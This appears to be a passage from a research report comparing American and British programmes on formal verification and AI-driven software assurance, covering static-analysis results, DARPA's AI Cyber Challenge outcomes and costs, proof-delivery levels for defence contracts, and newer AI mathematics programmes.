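|---|---|
| Cppcheck (not a formal method) | 0 |
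| Infer | 0 |
| ESBMC | 1 |
| Clang-tidy | 3 |
| IKOS | 17 |

IKOS was the most thorough tool, but it missed the memory leak that Clang-tidy found. These results come from one company and one small test program, and they describe tools operated by people. AI can now do much of the tedious work. When Claude proved that 123 libraries would not crash, nobody had to write notes for the prover. But AI does not solve the lack of documented requirements, which ARIA's teams also face when they write specifications for old infrastructure.

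#### From research to weapons

The US Senate's armed services committee has ordered the Pentagon to plan how to move DARPA's formal methods into everyday use. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, a presentation by the official responsible for software research, counts more than 20 cases in which military programmes have adopted them. He lists several reasons why there are not more. Few people have the skills, the tools fit badly into normal development, managers expect high costs, and no policy rewards adoption. PROVERS had deliberately left the wording of contracts to others, and the Pentagon now wants results that it can write into a contract. It is considering five levels:

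| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's structure |
| 2 | A description of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate that the software uses memory safely |
| 4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats |

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are roughly at level 3, and ARIA is aiming for level 5 with its threat models. Even level 5 covers only the threats that somebody has defined, so the committee overstated the case when it wrote that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities". Shull expects further evidence on costs and benefits from DARPA pilot projects that run until 2028.

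### The AI Cyber Challenge: finding bugs instead of proving their absence

In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven finalist teams built systems that search software for security holes and repair them without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, notes that the systems worked on real open-source projects in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the software so they could measure how many the systems missed. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US health research agency, and DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

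| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects an earlier count of 70 planted flaws. The teams also produced repairs for 11 of the real flaws, all in Java. Repairs took 45 minutes on average. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

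DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. This figure counts successes such as demonstrating a flaw and repairing it as separate tasks, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing in the final at $359,000. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws found, excluding the cost of building the systems. The search was still cheap, at less than a cent a line for 54 million lines of code, compared with $362 a line for seL4 and its first proof.

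Finding and repairing flaws this way is cheap, but it gives weaker assurance than a proof. Each repair fixes one flaw, whereas a proof rules out every flaw of a given kind, provided its assumptions are correct. The organisers knew that the systems had missed nine planted flaws, but nobody knows how many real ones remain. If the systems found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, about three were left, but there could be many more if real flaws are better hidden.

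But bug-finding works on existing software and needs little or no new specification. The finalists kept searching after the contest, with up to $200,000 available to each, and had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For most software, finding and fixing bugs is the sensible first step, and proof is worth the extra effort where a single missed vulnerability would be very damaging.

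### Mathematics and the newest programmes

DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) programme aims to speed up mathematical research by developing an AI co-author that can propose useful abstractions and prove results about them. NYU is one of 13 teams in the first group. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026) describes another team, whose members include the Fields Medallist Terence Tao. If UCLA's $5 million award is typical, the 13 teams will cost about $65 million.

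Two more programmes appeared in 2026. DARPA's Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC) aims to develop a mathematical theory of how groups of AI agents make scientific discoveries together. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, covers ways to interpret and control AI and protect it from attack. The two agencies were still asking university researchers for ideas in June, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. AI Forge is closer than AI Quantified to the original worry behind Safeguarded AI, that people may lose control of powerful systems.

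### How the American and British designs compare

The designs of these programmes differ in ways that matter whatever the results, but comparing the results can't isolate the effect of management. The programmes began up to nine years apart, when AI had very different abilities, and they differ in budget and customer. None has a control group. If AI Quantified succeeds, its narrower goal could explain that as well as its management could.

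**Aim.** DARPA exists to serve the US military, although the AI Cyber Challenge protected civilian software and AI Quantified is also meant for civilian use. ARIA's first plan was more ambitious because it was supposed to change how companies and governments everywhere deploy AI, so its success depended on international politics, which no research programme controls. AI Quantified succeeds if its predictions are accurate. ARIA's second plan has a similarly practical goal and differs mainly in that its users are civilian.

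In its best-funded year, ANSR received $19 million. That was about 0.5% of DARPA's total budget, using Fisher's 2021 figure, and about 5% of the $365 million that HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists for DARPA's 2025 applied research on computing, cybersecurity and AI. Safeguarded AI costs an average of £17 million a year, about 9% of what Parliament authorised ARIA to spend in 2025–26. DARPA can therefore fund several approaches at once and let some fail. ARIA had only one large programme in this field, so it had more reason to change the programme's purpose rather than let it fail.

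AI Quantified and PROVERS set their measures of success before they chose their teams. If AI Quantified's predictions are off by more than 5%, Shafto will find it hard to call the result a success. ARIA's 2024 plan had no such measure for its central forecast.

Fixed measures can also stop reflecting a programme's own progress. PROVERS counts how much of a proof people have to repair by hand. A commercial AI that rewrote every proof would bring that figure to zero, and the programme would meet its target through somebody else's work. ARIA's public theses let outsiders compare the old plan with the new one and judge the reasons for the change. The best design would have both fixed measures and public theses, and ARIA's eight-week attack cycles bring ARIA closer to that.

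PROVERS pairs its researchers with companies that already supply the armed forces, which gives them real systems to work on from the start. ARIA promises to introduce its teams to infrastructure operators, who are under no obligation to buy anything. Even with the Pentagon as a customer, adoption in the US has been slow. Nearly a decade after Little Bird's test flight, the Senate still had to ask the Pentagon for a plan to use the technology. ARIA has no such customer, so adoption will probably take longer than the research.

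ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because it expected companies to supply the same skills. The AI Cyber Challenge was much less vulnerable to this problem because it fixed the task and let teams use any model, so their tools improved as the models did. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of model access for the final. In a discussion published by DARPA, Fisher and her colleagues said that AI contributed far more than people had expected when the contest began. Better models probably explain part of the rise in scores between the two rounds, but the teams also had a year to improve their systems, and the tasks changed.

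ANSR's budget fell sharply in 2026. Forecast International attributes the fall to a budget reorganisation and to the programme probably nearing its end, not to progress in AI.

expMath is the most exposed of the American programmes. Its three-year schedule began in January 2026, and in the same year Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Work on finding proofs could therefore become redundant well before 2028, as ARIA thought special training would. The search for useful abstractions may keep its value longer, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth having.
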